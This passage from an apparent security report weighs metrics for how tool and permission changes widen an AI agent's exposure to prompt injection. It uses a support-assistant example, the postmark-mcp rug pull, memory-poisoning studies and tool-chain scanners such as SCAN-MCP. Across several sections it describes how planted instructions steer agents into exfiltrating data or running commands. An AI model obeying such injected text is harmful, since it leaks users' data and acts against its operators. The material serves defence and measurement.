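Browser makers dealt with a similar problem years ago, because extensions also update themselves after the user has approved them. According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, Chrome compares the permissions that a new version requests with all those the user has ever granted and not revoked. If the new version needs more, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. It ignores permissions that it treats as harmless or that an existing one already covers, such as access to one Google site for an extension that can already access every Google site.

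SchemaCaps makes a similar comparison for arguments, but it compares each update only with the most recent schema it accepted. An argument that disappears and comes back can therefore need approval again, whereas Chrome requires no new approval when an extension drops a permission and later restores it.

If a Firefox user refuses an extension update's new permissions, the old version stays installed and continues to work, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*. An operator could likewise keep the old version of a server that runs on their own machine. With a remote server, the supplier may already have replaced the old version, so the operator must often accept the new tool or do without it.

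Browser extensions also show that these prompts can lose suppliers many users. Maddock, in *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, describes losing 50,000 users within a few days of an update that needed one more permission. Normally, about 700 users uninstalled the extension each day. Palant (2016), in *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions*, suggests that such prompts encourage developers to request very broad permissions from the start.

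Checking permissions can save reviewers work. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (2021) estimated that such a check for JavaScript packages would reduce the effort of reviewing updates by 6% to 52%, since reviewers could skip updates that involve no permissions. SchemaCaps's 46% saving over pinning the input schema is near the top of that range, though the two studies measured different things.

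### New behaviour behind the same definition

None of these checks can detect an update that changes only what the code does. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) describes a group that spent seven years building trusted extensions and then turned them malicious through silent updates. The extensions presumably already had the permissions they needed, since a request for more would have alerted users.

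The same has happened with an MCP server. The email company Postmark reported that someone had published a package called postmark-mcp under Postmark's name and built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Checking the input schema would have revealed this only if the attacker had declared the copying as an argument, which they had no reason to do.

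Bhatt and colleagues call this kind of betrayal a rug pull. They suggest adding a hash of the underlying service's interface to the signed definition. The hash would reveal a change to the interface, but a dishonest supplier can keep the interface the same and rewrite the code behind it.

Honest updates can have the same effect. Kim and Kang compared two releases of the reference server for Git whose definitions matched in every relevant respect. Given the same argument, the older release created a file and the newer one rejected it. They found a similar pair of releases of the database server DBHub, where the older one changed data even in read-only mode. The newer release was safer in both cases, so returning to the older one would quietly widen what the agent can do.

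Pinning a tool's version helps with code on the operator's own machine, but much less when the tool depends on an outside service. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. From day 22 onward, seven tools gave different results, although every server's recorded version was unchanged. Different results don't necessarily mean the tools gained authority, and one of them reports current conditions, which should vary. Freezing a tool's definition doesn't solve the problem either. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, ChatGPT locks a submitted app's tool list but still sends calls to the developer's live server.

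Ameur and colleagues confirmed this limit in a staged test. When a tool's behaviour changed but its schema stayed the same, the change got past every rule, including full pinning. The test replaced the model with a script that always obeyed the planted instruction, so it shows which calls the proxy blocks but not how often a real agent would misuse a new argument. They also applied the rules to six real updates, including Desktop Commander's. SchemaCaps and pinning stopped all six and the compatibility rule stopped none, though they compared only the published definitions and didn't run the servers.

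### Change D under each rule

Suppose the original schema of write_note requires one argument, text, and rejects any others. Change D is compatible because a call with only text still works. Before the update, the only possible value of webhook_url is "absent". Afterward it can also be any web address, so Values(new) − Values(old) isn't empty and the change is amplifying.

The first five steps of SchemaCaps don't stop the update, assuming the server keeps its name, start command and labels. Step 6 does, because webhook_url is new and the old schema allowed no undeclared arguments. The assistant then can't write notes until someone decides what to do. The operator could reject the update, or accept it on the condition that webhook_url is absent or contains one of the company's own addresses. The proxy would then refuse any call that breaks this condition. Both kinds of pinning would also hold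 the update for approval, but the compatibility rule would let it through.

SchemaCaps gives a different result if the original schema accepts undeclared arguments, as schemas in this format do by default. Under that schema, the agent could already send a webhook_url with any value, even though the old server would have ignored it. The update therefore adds nothing to Values, and SchemaCaps accepts it without a prompt. An operator who relies on the rule should reject such open schemas at the first approval, because otherwise a supplier can avoid later prompts by publishing one from the start.

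Change D adds one access pair, "send text to an outside address", which raises the assistant's total from 3 to 4. The tickets are still its only untrusted input, but a customer can now use a ticket to tell the assistant to copy a document into a note and put the customer's own web address in webhook_url. If the company has also approved Change B, that document could come from payroll.

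## Counting untrusted inputs and their paths to harmful actions

Change D would let write_note send text to an outside address. The new access pair records this ability, but not that a customer could trigger it through a ticket. To measure how much a change could help an attacker, the operator also has to list the texts that might steer the agent and the actions each one could lead to.

### Who can write what the agent reads

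The list should cover everything that enters the model's context, including text that nobody thinks of as a message to the agent.

| What the agent reads | Outsiders who may be able to write to it |
|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one |
| Mail | Anyone who knows the address |
| Support tickets | Customers |
| Tool descriptions | The supplier of the tool server |
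| Tool results | The supplier, and whoever wrote the content that the tool returns |
| Shared documents | Guests and partners with editing rights |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent saved earlier |

Data type, which the classical attack-surface model uses to weight stored data, matters much less for an agent, since the same malicious sentence can work in a web page, a spreadsheet cell or an error log. Who can write to the source matters more. Meta's security guidance, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), gives the example of an email assistant that processes only mail from trusted senders. This assistant reads the same kind of text as one that opens everything, but a stranger can't easily send it instructions. Meta also describes a coding agent that filters all its data sources by author.

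Sources that look internal are easy to misclassify as trusted. A sales database, for example, may include rows submitted through a form on the company's website. Logs can also contain untrusted input. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a flaw in a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines, where log contents could influence the agent's next tool call.

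The support assistant's count of 1 untrusted input leaves out its tool descriptions, which would also be untrusted if outside suppliers wrote them. The count assumes that the company has read the descriptions, holds any new wording for approval, and trusts the servers to return only what is in the stores. If the company doesn't hold new wording for approval, each outside supplier should count as another untrusted input.

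A trusted source can also become untrustworthy. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider an attacker who takes over a service the agent relies on, such as a mail account. An operator who counted every source as untrusted for this reason would learn little from the total. It is more useful to record who can write to each source, so the operator can redo the count if one of those groups stops being trustworthy.

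### How memory prolongs an exposure

An agent that saves an attacker's instruction in its memory may keep following it long after the original web page or email is gone.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two kits for building agents. For each of 36 tools per kit, they made a safe version and a risky one. They stored an instruction to use the risky version in the agent's memory, cleared the conversation and gave the agent an ordinary task. The agents chose the risky version in at least 97% of trials. They never chose it when the memory was empty or held only harmless entries.

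The effect persisted for more than 30 rounds. Correcting the agent in conversation didn't stop it, because the agent retrieved the same instruction from memory in later tasks. Adding 100 harmless entries made little difference. When the agent summarised text before saving it, only 61% to 64% of the instructions survived, but all of those still worked. Storing the developer's rules separately from users' preferences, and telling the model to put the rules first, reduced the rate to 3% in one combination of model and kit but left it at 100% in another.

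All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The main tests also put the instruction straight into memory, so they show how long a stored instruction can last, but not how easily a stranger's web page could get one stored.

The inventory should list memory separately whenever an agent can save text from an untrusted input and read it later. The support assistant has no memory of this kind, because only staff read its notes. If the team let the assistant search its old notes, it could read a customer's instruction again months after the ticket was closed. The number of untrusted inputs would rise from 1 to 2, even though outsiders had gained no new access.

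Memory can also link an untrusted input to a harmful action when the agent never had access to both at once. Suppose an agent can read the web in March, loses web access in April and gains email in May. An instruction it saved from a web page in March could still make it send an email in May. Removing a source therefore doesn't remove its risk until someone has also checked or cleared the memory.

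### From inputs to paths

An untrusted input is dangerous because of what it can make the agent do. An input-to-action path is a route by which an untrusted input can influence a consequential action, meaning one that changes something or sends data out. The operator can count these paths in five steps:

1. List the untrusted inputs.
2. List the consequential actions in the agent's reach, including those that take several steps.
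3. Draw a link from each input to the agent and from the agent to each action. Add links for chains of tools, memory and other agents.
4. Remove every link that an enforced control blocks.
5. Count the pairs of one input and one action that are still connected.

Each connected pair of input and action counts once, because several routes may join the same pair and an agent that works in a loop can produce endless variations. If nothing blocks any link, the total is the number of inputs multiplied by the number of actions, because anything the agent reads can influence anything it does. The support assistant starts with one input and one action, so it has a single path, from the tickets to the notes.

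Step 4 requires the most judgement. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends tracing the path from untrusted text to an action and finding the independent boundary that limits the effect. It distinguishes enforced controls, such as a policy that blocks an unapproved destination, from advisory ones, such as a second model that recommends a closer look. Only an enforced control removes a link. In OpenAI's example, a code repository contains instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block the unsafe changes, and the agent can propose a fix but can't merge it. The hostile text can still waste the agent's time or lead to a bad proposal, but it has no path to the live product.

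A control has to block the attacker to remove a path. Suppose the support team restricted send_email so that it could send only to the customer who opened the ticket. The assistant could no longer write to strangers, but the path from the tickets would remain, because that customer may be the attacker.

Human approval is harder to classify. Meta accepts it as a safeguard but cautions that a user may blindly confirm a warning. OpenAI points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't prevent the agent from reading sensitive records or leaking them by another permitted route. A cautious operator could separately report the paths that need approval, instead of deleting them.

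Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw a similar graph but use it to calculate a "privilege-escalation distance", the smallest number of links between any untrusted input and any privileged action. A larger distance means more barriers. If writing a note counts as privileged, the support assistant's distance is two links, from the ticket to the agent and from the agent to the note. Changes A and C would leave it at two, since they add routes of the same length. The distance is better for checking whether a redesign has put another barrier in an attacker's way than for measuring what a new tool adds.

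### Two rules for dangerous combinations

Many operators will want a quicker method than building a graph. The best-known shortcut is to check whether an agent can access private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection", calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

Many tools let an agent communicate with the outside. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) points out that any tool that makes a web request can carry data out, whether it calls another service or just loads an image. A link that the agent shows its user can also carry data out if the user clicks on it. A single server can supply all three elements of the trifecta. Willison's example is GitHub's server, which could read issues filed by strangers, open private code repositories and create pull requests that exposed what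 it had found.

Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' email and can delete files is dangerous even if it can't send anything out.

Meta's rule, inspired partly by the trifecta, fills much of this gap. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

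- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta also allows an agent to switch between permitted pairs. For example, it could browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

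In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as "safe". The rule permits this pair, but it can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public website could fill the site with false information. Meta says that satisfying the rule is not enough to protect an agent, and that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

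The rule applies only within a single session, which is another weakness if the agent has memory. An agent could read a hostile web page in one session and open private files in the next, and satisfy the rule both times. An instruction saved to memory from the page in the first session would still be there in the second.

Both rules give only a yes or no, which is their main drawback for measuring change. The support assistant already reads untrusted tickets, which also contain customers' private details. Changes A, C and D would each complete the trifecta by adding a way to send data out. Once the company had approved one of them, the other two would not change the result. Under Meta's rule, the assistant has all three properties from the start, because it can also write notes. The rule rightly requires supervision, but none of the four proposed changes would alter the result.

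### Chains that single-tool checks miss

Step 3 of the path count includes chains of tools, and there is now large-scale evidence that these chains matter. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAN-MCP, a program that looks for dangerous chains within a server. In one example, one tool runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, and another writes files. The first tool checks the text of a command but not the contents of any file the command runs, so an attacker can use the second tool to write a script containing a forbidden command, then use the first to run it.

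A conventional analysis of the code finds no connection between these tools, because neither calls the other. The connection appears only when an agent or a user runs one after the other. SCAN-MCP finds such chains in four stages:

1. It locates the code behind each tool and labels what the tool takes in and what it can do, such as read a file or run a command.
2. For every ordered pair of tools, a language model judges whether the first could supply data to the second or create a condition that the second needs.
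3. Fixed rules keep only chains that start with an untrusted input, end in a potentially harmful operation, pass data along at least one link and contain at most four tools.
4. A language model writes a test for each remaining chain and specifies the effect that should follow. Chains that get this far become reports.

Zha and colleagues ran the program on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 described chains. They tried to reproduce all 150 reports from a random sample of 100 servers, and confirmed 105 of the 130 reports about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains.

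For each of the 19 confirmed chains, the researchers also ran the final tool alone, from the same starting state and with the same privileges. They tried valid, repeated and encoded inputs, and none produced the harmful effect. Three existing scanners that check tools one at a time reported no chains on the same servers, and a language model that read the raw code found six of the 19. When the researchers switched off SCAN-MCP's comparison between tools, it confirmed the same 105 single-tool flaws but no chains. A company that approves tools one at a time could therefore check every tool correctly and still miss all 19 chains.

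The 8,422 chains are reports rather than confirmed flaws. Counting chains that end in the same tool and have the same type of problem as one leaves 6,848. Although 19 of the 20 sampled chain reports were confirmed, the true confirmation rate could still be about 75%, and the sample included none from servers with 50 or more tools, which produced 31% of all chain reports. SCAN-MCP also misses some real chains. With its filters off, it produced eight more confirmed chains, but also far more false reports.

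The tests show that these chains work when an analyst runs the tools in order. This is enough for a path count, which records what an input could cause. The tests don't show how often an agent would follow a planted instruction to run a chain, which depends on the model.

The script example also affects step 4. The list of forbidden commands is an enforced control, but it doesn't block the path to deleting files, because the agent can get round it with another tool. Before removing a link, an operator should check the control against all the agent's tools. SCAN-MCP can't do all of this, because it examines only chains within one server. If the support assistant's tickets, documents and notes were each on a separate server, it would find no chain between them.

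### Data flow into and out of a server

A tool can also take consequential actions that its description doesn't mention. Hou and colleagues built a program that traces data through a server's code in both directions. It identifies consequential actions by following the arguments of a tool call to sensitive operations, such as running a command or querying a database. It also identifies untrusted inputs by following outside content, such as a web page, to the result that the tool returns to the model.

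The program found 30 of 32 known flaws in MCP servers, while the best of four existing tools found 11. In eight of the 32 cases, data could flow both ways, so content returned by one tool call could contribute to a harmful operation in another.

The program found 549 possible problems in 15,452 public code repositories. Manual review confirmed 118 dangerous paths in 87 servers, and 111 of those paths allowed an attacker to run code. One was in a text editor whose "view" command passed an unsanitized folder name to the command line. Another server looked up public security reports and ran part of each reply as code. An operator going by the descriptions of these two functions would probably have listed both as read-only and left them out of the consequential actions.

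The review also shows which controls remove a path from untrusted input to a harmful action. Hou and colleagues accept, for example, a strict list of allowed values or a web address whose main part is fixed. The text editor checked only that a file path was complete, which doesn't help because a complete path can still contain a command. In the first round of review, the most common reason for rejecting a reported problem was that the user's input didn't control where a request went.

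Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, scanned 39,884 repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, each confirmed by getting an agent to trigger it. This is far fewer than SCAN-MCP's 27,123 reports, partly because they count only confirmed cases and partly because they define a flaw more narrowly. They exclude tools that are meant to run commands, whereas Zha and colleagues include one as a case study. The broader definition suits a path count better, because a command tool that works as intended still counts as a consequential action if a stranger's text can lead the agent to use it.

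### Changes A and C, separately and together

Change A adds one consequential action, sending email outside the company. The tickets can now lead to a note or an email, so there are 2 paths.

Change C adds web pages as an untrusted input. It also adds a consequential action, requesting a web page, because the address can contain data. An instruction in a ticket could make the assistant request a page from the attacker's website with another customer's details in the address, and the attacker could then read them in the website's log. With two inputs and two actions, there are four paths.

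| Configuration | Untrusted inputs | Consequential actions | Paths | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 (tickets) | 1 (write a note) | 1 | |
| With Change A | 1 | 2 (also send email) | 2 | 1 |
| With Change C | 2 (also web pages) | 2 (also make a web request) | 4 | 3 |
| With both | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

If two reviewers each compare one change with the current configuration, they will report increases of 1 and 3 paths, for a total of 4. Making both changes adds 5. The extra path runs from web pages to email. Neither comparison includes it because it needs an input that only Change C provides and an action that only Change A provides.

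In general, suppose one change adds s₁ inputs and t₁ actions, and another adds s₂ inputs and t₂ actions. If nothing blocks any link, the joint increase exceeds the sum of the separate increases by:

s₁t₂ + s₂t₁

For Changes A and C, this is 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1. The gap can grow quickly. If ten teams each proposed a tool that added one input and one action to the original assistant, reviewers assessing each tool separately would count 3 new paths per tool, or 30 in all, but approving all ten would add 120.

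Updating the starting point after each approval avoids this error. If Change A is already live, adding Change C raises the count from 2 to 6, so the two increases correctly add up to 5. But Change C now appears to add 4 paths instead of 3, because the size of a change depends on what came before it. Reviewers should therefore record which configuration they compared each change with, and measure pending changes together.

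The count can also show how many paths a control would remove. The team wants fetch_web only for checking the status of outside services, so the company could restrict it to a fixed list of complete web addresses. The status pages would still be an untrusted input, because outsiders write them, but the assistant could no longer put a customer's details in an address. Change C would then give 2 paths instead of 4, and both changes together would give 4 instead of 6.

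Change B adds no paths, because staff write all of its new documents and it gives the assistant no new actions. If the company approved both changes, there would be 2 paths, the same as with Change A alone, but a customer's ticket could now lead the assistant to email out the payroll.

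## Weighting the counts and combining them into a score

So far, each document store in Change B adds one access pair to the count, whether it holds salaries or IT manuals, even though emailing out the payroll is worse than emailing out a help article. If the totals are to reflect possible harm, some items need more weight than others, and someone has to choose the weights.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, by Iyer and Babu, puts the weights on tools. A tool is low risk if it only reads or summarises, and medium risk if it changes the user's own data in a way the user can reverse, such as saving a draft. It is high risk if its effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer something of value. Medium- and high-risk tools are "risk-bearing", and each needs an authorization, such as a record that the user has confirmed an email's recipient. Iyer and Babu calculate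 three measures from the tools the agent can see at a given step:

- attack surface: the number of visible risk-bearing tools
- unauthorized exposure: the number of visible risk-bearing tools whose authorization is missing
- weighted attack surface: the sum of the visible tools' weights, with 0 for low risk, 1 for medium and 4 for high

The support assistant starts with a weighted sum of 1, because its write_note tool is medium risk and its other two tools only read. Change A adds a high-risk tool, send_email, which raises the sum to 5.

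Iyer and Babu chose 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count for more than two medium ones, but 3 would also do that. They argue that the exact value hardly matters for their purpose, steering an agent towards safer routes. It matters more to an operator who uses the sum to compare changes.

### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

That purpose is a defence called Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which selects the tools an agent can see before each step:

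1. It searches for a sequence of tools that leads to the user's goal. Each sequence has a score, the number of tools plus λ times the sum of their risk weights, and the lowest score wins.
2. It takes the tools in that sequence that can run now.
3. It hides any risk-bearing tool whose authorization is missing.
4. If this leaves nothing, it shows a tool that can obtain the authorization, for example by asking the user to confirm a recipient. If no such tool exists, it stops and asks for help.

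The operator sets λ. At the default of 2, one high-risk tool costs as much as eight extra steps.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own benchmark, RiskGate, which has 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files, and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before the agent has authorization for it, or when the task doesn't need it. For each of these, they planted three differently worded instructions in the text a tool returned, telling the agent to send, share or delete something, which gave 240 attack trials per method. In place of a model, they used a simple program that obeys the planted instruction whenever it can see the tool needed to carry it out.

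| Tools the agent can see | Risk-bearing tools per step | Weighted sum per step | Unauthorized exposures per task | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's wording | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 100% |
| Those that can run at this point | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% |
| Those needed for the next step | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% |
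| Risk-Aware Causal Gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods, except that it completed only 89% under gating when λ was 0.5. At that setting, the penalty was too small to steer the search away from a risky shortcut, and the task stopped when the gate hid the tool the shortcut needed.

The results don't show that the weighted sum predicts risk, even though the sum falls from row to row and attack success never rises. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the targeted tool, and an agent can't call a tool it can't see, so attacks on a withheld tool fail by construction. The sizes of the drops don't match either, because attack success depended on whether the agent could see one particular tool. Cutting the sum from 95 to 7.77 stopped no attacks, while cutting it from 0.45 to 0.34 stopped all that remained.

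Seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier, gave the same results for the last two rows, 25% and 0%. The figures are uniform because of how the test was designed. Iyer and Babu built a risky shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks, and they acknowledge that the 25% rate reflects this choice. They consider the most important gap to be the lack of a test on somebody else's benchmark.

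The protection also depends on the assumption that only trusted steps, such as a user's confirmation, can create an authorization. When Iyer and Babu let the planted text forge the authorization, attack success rose from 0% to 25%, the same as without the gate. The unauthorized-exposure count would stay at zero even when such an attack succeeds, because any authorization that is present, including a forged one, counts as valid.

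### Privilege-escalation distance

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring privilege-escalation distance, the smallest number of links between an untrusted input and a privileged action. These links can be weighted too. Each has a length of 1 by default, but an operator could assign a length of 5 to a link that requires human approval, for example. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give no measured values for this distance, which they propose alongside other measures, such as the share of test scenarios in which an agent breaks its policy.

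The distance is the length of the shortest route, so a change affects it only by creating a shorter route or lengthening the shortest one. Changes A, B and C all leave the support assistant's distance at two. The distance also depends on how detailed the graph is. Showing the document retrieval program as a separate stage would add a link to some routes without making any attack harder.

### Three measures and three rankings

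The other measures do distinguish the three changes, but they disagree about which is the largest.

| Change | Tool-risk sum | Access pairs | Input-to-action paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: add send_email | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| B: widen the search credential | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| C: add fetch_web | 0 | +1 | +3 |

Change A ranks first on tool risk, B on access pairs, and C on paths. Each ranking is reasonable because A lets the assistant do something irreversible outside the company, B gives it access to the payroll store, and C lets anyone with a website write text that the assistant reads.

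An obvious way to settle the matter is to multiply each column by a weight and add up the results.

| Weights for tool risk, pairs and paths | A | B | C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | A |
| 1, 2, 1 | 7 | 8 | 5 | B |
| 1, 1, 3 | 8 | 4 | 10 | C |

All of these weights are plausible, so a manager who wanted one of the changes approved could easily choose a set that made another change look worse.

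The first table also depends on a debatable label. It counts fetch_web as low risk because the tool reads pages. But fetch_web can also send data out in the URL it requests, and visibility to outsiders is one of the criteria for high risk. Iyer and Babu advise using the higher label in doubtful cases. Doing so would add 4 for Change C and tie it with Change A on tool risk.

### Arithmetic on labels

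Low, medium and high are ordinal labels. They have an order but no known distances between them, and a sum requires those distances. Iyer and Babu give medium risk a weight of 1 and high risk a weight of 4, which makes one high-risk tool equal to four medium ones, but no measurement of harm supports that ratio. The damage potential-effort ratio for ordinary software has the same weakness.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a score for agents at financial institutions with different weights, 2.5 for a tool that makes reversible changes and 5 for one that makes irreversible changes. Suppose one deployment change adds three tools that save drafts and another adds a single tool that sends money. Under Iyer and Babu's weights, the three draft tools score 3 in total and the payment tool scores 4. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's, they score 7.5 and 5, so a reviewer who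 starts with the highest score would review a different change first under each scheme.

Many harmless tools can also dominate a summed score. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a hypothetical agent that only indexes documents but has 60 read-only tools, each worth 0.5. Their simplest formula multiplies the agent's possible impact by its autonomy and adds the tool total, which gives the indexer 2 + 30 = 32. An agent that appraises loan collateral would get only 29.

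To fix this, they cap the tool total at 20 and give it less weight than impact and autonomy. The indexer's score falls to 9.2, well inside the lowest of three risk tiers. The cap and lower weight make sense for ranking whole agents, but they make the score worse at measuring change. Four irreversible tools reach the cap, so a fifth that makes wire transfers adds nothing to the score. The tool total can also contribute at most 8 points, and the middle tier starts at 15.2. An agent with less than 7.2 points from impact and autonomy therefore stays in the lowest tier whatever tools it gains, unless someone also raises one of those two ratings.

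The agent risk score from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a similar problem at the top of its scale. The score starts from the severity of a technical flaw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale from 0 to 10. It then adds part of the remaining gap to 10, based on ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, tools and memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. For a flaw with a severity of 9.4, raising the sum of the feature ratings from 5 to 9 moves the score only from 9.7 to 9.9 at OWASP's default settings. OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same severity band as equivalent, so this large expansion of the agent would not change the flaw's priority.

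OWASP also warns users never to average its scores, because the distances between them have no fixed meaning. But its formula adds ten ordinal ratings, so gaining long-term memory can raise an agent's score by the same amount as gaining broad, high-authority tools.

### Double counting and sensitivity to weights

Adding measures can count one fact several times. In the equal-weights total for the support assistant, all 6 of Change A's points come from a single email tool, which appears once as a risky tool, once as an access pair and once as the end of a path. The payroll store appears only among the access pairs. Change A therefore scores higher partly because the measures overlap.

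Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, tried to allow for overlap in a score for agent skills. They rate each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: how easily outside text can redirect it (R), how sensitive its data is (D), how hard its actions are to undo (U), how far harm could spread (S), and how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills (C). The score, from 0 to 10, is:

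(2R + 1.5D + 1.5U + 2S + 2C) / 2.7

Data and irreversibility have lower weights because they tend to overlap with the CVSS score, which Hossain and colleagues report alongside this score. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a companion to SkillVetBench, uses the same weights, but on the grounds that sensitive data and irreversible actions make an attack worse without giving the attacker a way in. Both reasons are sensible, but neither justifies choosing 1.5 over, say, 1.

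The choice of weights can change the label of a skill with uneven ratings, although Hossain and colleagues, who call the weights a design choice, report that they make little difference. The average skill that tampers with an agent's memory scores 6.65 with their weights and 6.59 with equal ones, but its ratings are similar on all five dimensions, so almost any weights would give a similar result. A skill that permanently deletes a user's own payment records, rated 3 for data, 3 for irreversibility and 0 for everything else, would score 3.3 ("Low") with their weights and 4.0 ("Medium") with equal ones. The choice of formula also affected labels in AgentRiskBOM, whose two formulas gave the same label to only six of 13 agents.

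### Disagreement between raters

However good the formula is, someone has to supply the ratings. Two people separately labelled the tools in RiskGate and disagreed about cases such as whether saving a draft is low or medium risk. Iyer and Babu resolved these disagreements by taking the higher label, which is cautious but doesn't show whether a third person would agree.

There is much more evidence on how consistently people rate flaws with CVSS. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent ratings even for very common types of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of that group gave different severity ratings. The share of individual ratings that changed was probably lower, because each person rated several flaws. The inconsistency had more to do with ambiguous questions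 on the scale than with the raters' experience, which suggests that clearer definitions would help more than better-trained reviewers.

The problem remains when language models replace people. Hossain and colleagues report that four models judging the same skills flagged between 35% and 95% of them as vulnerable. All four are older open-weight models, and newer ones may agree more. A company that changes the model in its scoring program could still see its scores shift even if its agents stay the same.

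These disagreements affect some measures more than others. Two reviewers who use the same list of document stores should both find that Change B adds four access pairs, but they may well disagree about whether reading contracts is medium or high risk.

### One score or several

Supporters of a single score point out that a reviewer with 50 proposed changes needs to know which to check first, and three columns of numbers don't provide an order. If the company doesn't choose weights, each reviewer will combine the columns by instinct, with weights that nobody can see or correct. A published formula at least applies the same weights to every change, and its owners can adjust it as evidence comes in. OWASP, for example, describes its discount for strong safeguards as provisional and plans to recalibrate it with data from real deployments.

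There is some evidence that a formula can capture expert judgement well. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, asked 12 experts to compare 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database. They combined the answers and looked for the scores closest to CVSS's own that fully agreed with the combined answers. The CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. This fits with the survey by Wunder and colleagues, because the equation works well on agreed ratings but people often disagree about the ratings. In that survey, 85% of users called CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

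However, Mell and colleagues compared the equation with the opinions of experts from the group that maintains CVSS, not with data on attacks. Scores for agents don't yet have even this much support. Recalibrating the weights also requires a record of which changes led to harm, and few companies will have enough incidents to adjust three weights with confidence.

Some proposals would use a single number to decide whether an agent may act, rather than only to order a queue. *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* suggests dividing the trust in an agent's current state by the risk of its next action. The system would run the action if the ratio is high, ask the user if it is middling and refuse if it is low. The distances between ratings matter in this scheme, because doubling a risk rating halves the ratio and could turn an automatic approval into a refusal.

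A total hides the reason for a score, which is the case for reporting several numbers. Hossain and colleagues keep their agent score, the CVSS score and a verdict separate because the disagreements between them are informative. For example, skills that expose data average only 1.84 on CVSS, but the model judge still rates them as suspicious. For the support assistant, a reviewer can't tell what to fix from Change A's total of 6, but can trace Change C's three added paths directly to the web tool.

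A single score can also be mistaken for a measure of intent. The companion benchmark labels a skill "malicious" if it scores 7 or more. One of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes matching messages on request, scores 7.2. It can do a lot of damage, but nothing in its description suggests that its author meant harm.

A company can partly rank changes without combining their separate numbers into a score. If one change scores at least as high as another on every measure and higher on at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weights. None of Changes A, B and C outranks another in this way. But if the team restricts fetch_web to a fixed list of addresses, Change C adds one path instead of three, and A then outranks it whatever the weights. Change B's rank still depends on the weights, because it adds the most access pairs and no paths. To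 place it, the reviewer has to judge openly how the danger of opening payroll to the assistant compares, for the company, with the danger of letting it send email.

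## Whether these measures predict attacks

Ranking changes by a measure makes sense only if higher numbers go with more danger. A measure is valid to the extent that it tracks what it should, here the risk of a successful attack or of damage. Construct validity is whether it captures the right thing. For example, a count of access pairs should reflect what an intruder could do through the agent, not how an administrator words the rules. Reliability is whether two people who measure the same configuration get the same answer. Predictive validity is whether higher numbers for agents or changes are followed by more attacks or worse ones.

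Counts of access pairs should be more reliable than severity ratings. It is harder to show that these measures predict attacks, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary software.

### Experts, bulletins and patches

Manadhata and colleagues first asked likely users of their model whether its assumptions made sense. They surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators by email, 15 of them at universities, four at companies and one at a government agency.

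| Assumption | Agree | Disagree | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods belong in the attack surface | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Channels belong in it | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Stored data belongs in it | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| The damage-effort ratio indicates how likely an attack on a resource is | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| A method's privilege indicates damage | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| A method's access rights indicate effort | 70% | 5% | 25% |
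| A channel's access rights indicate effort | 75% | 5% | 20% |
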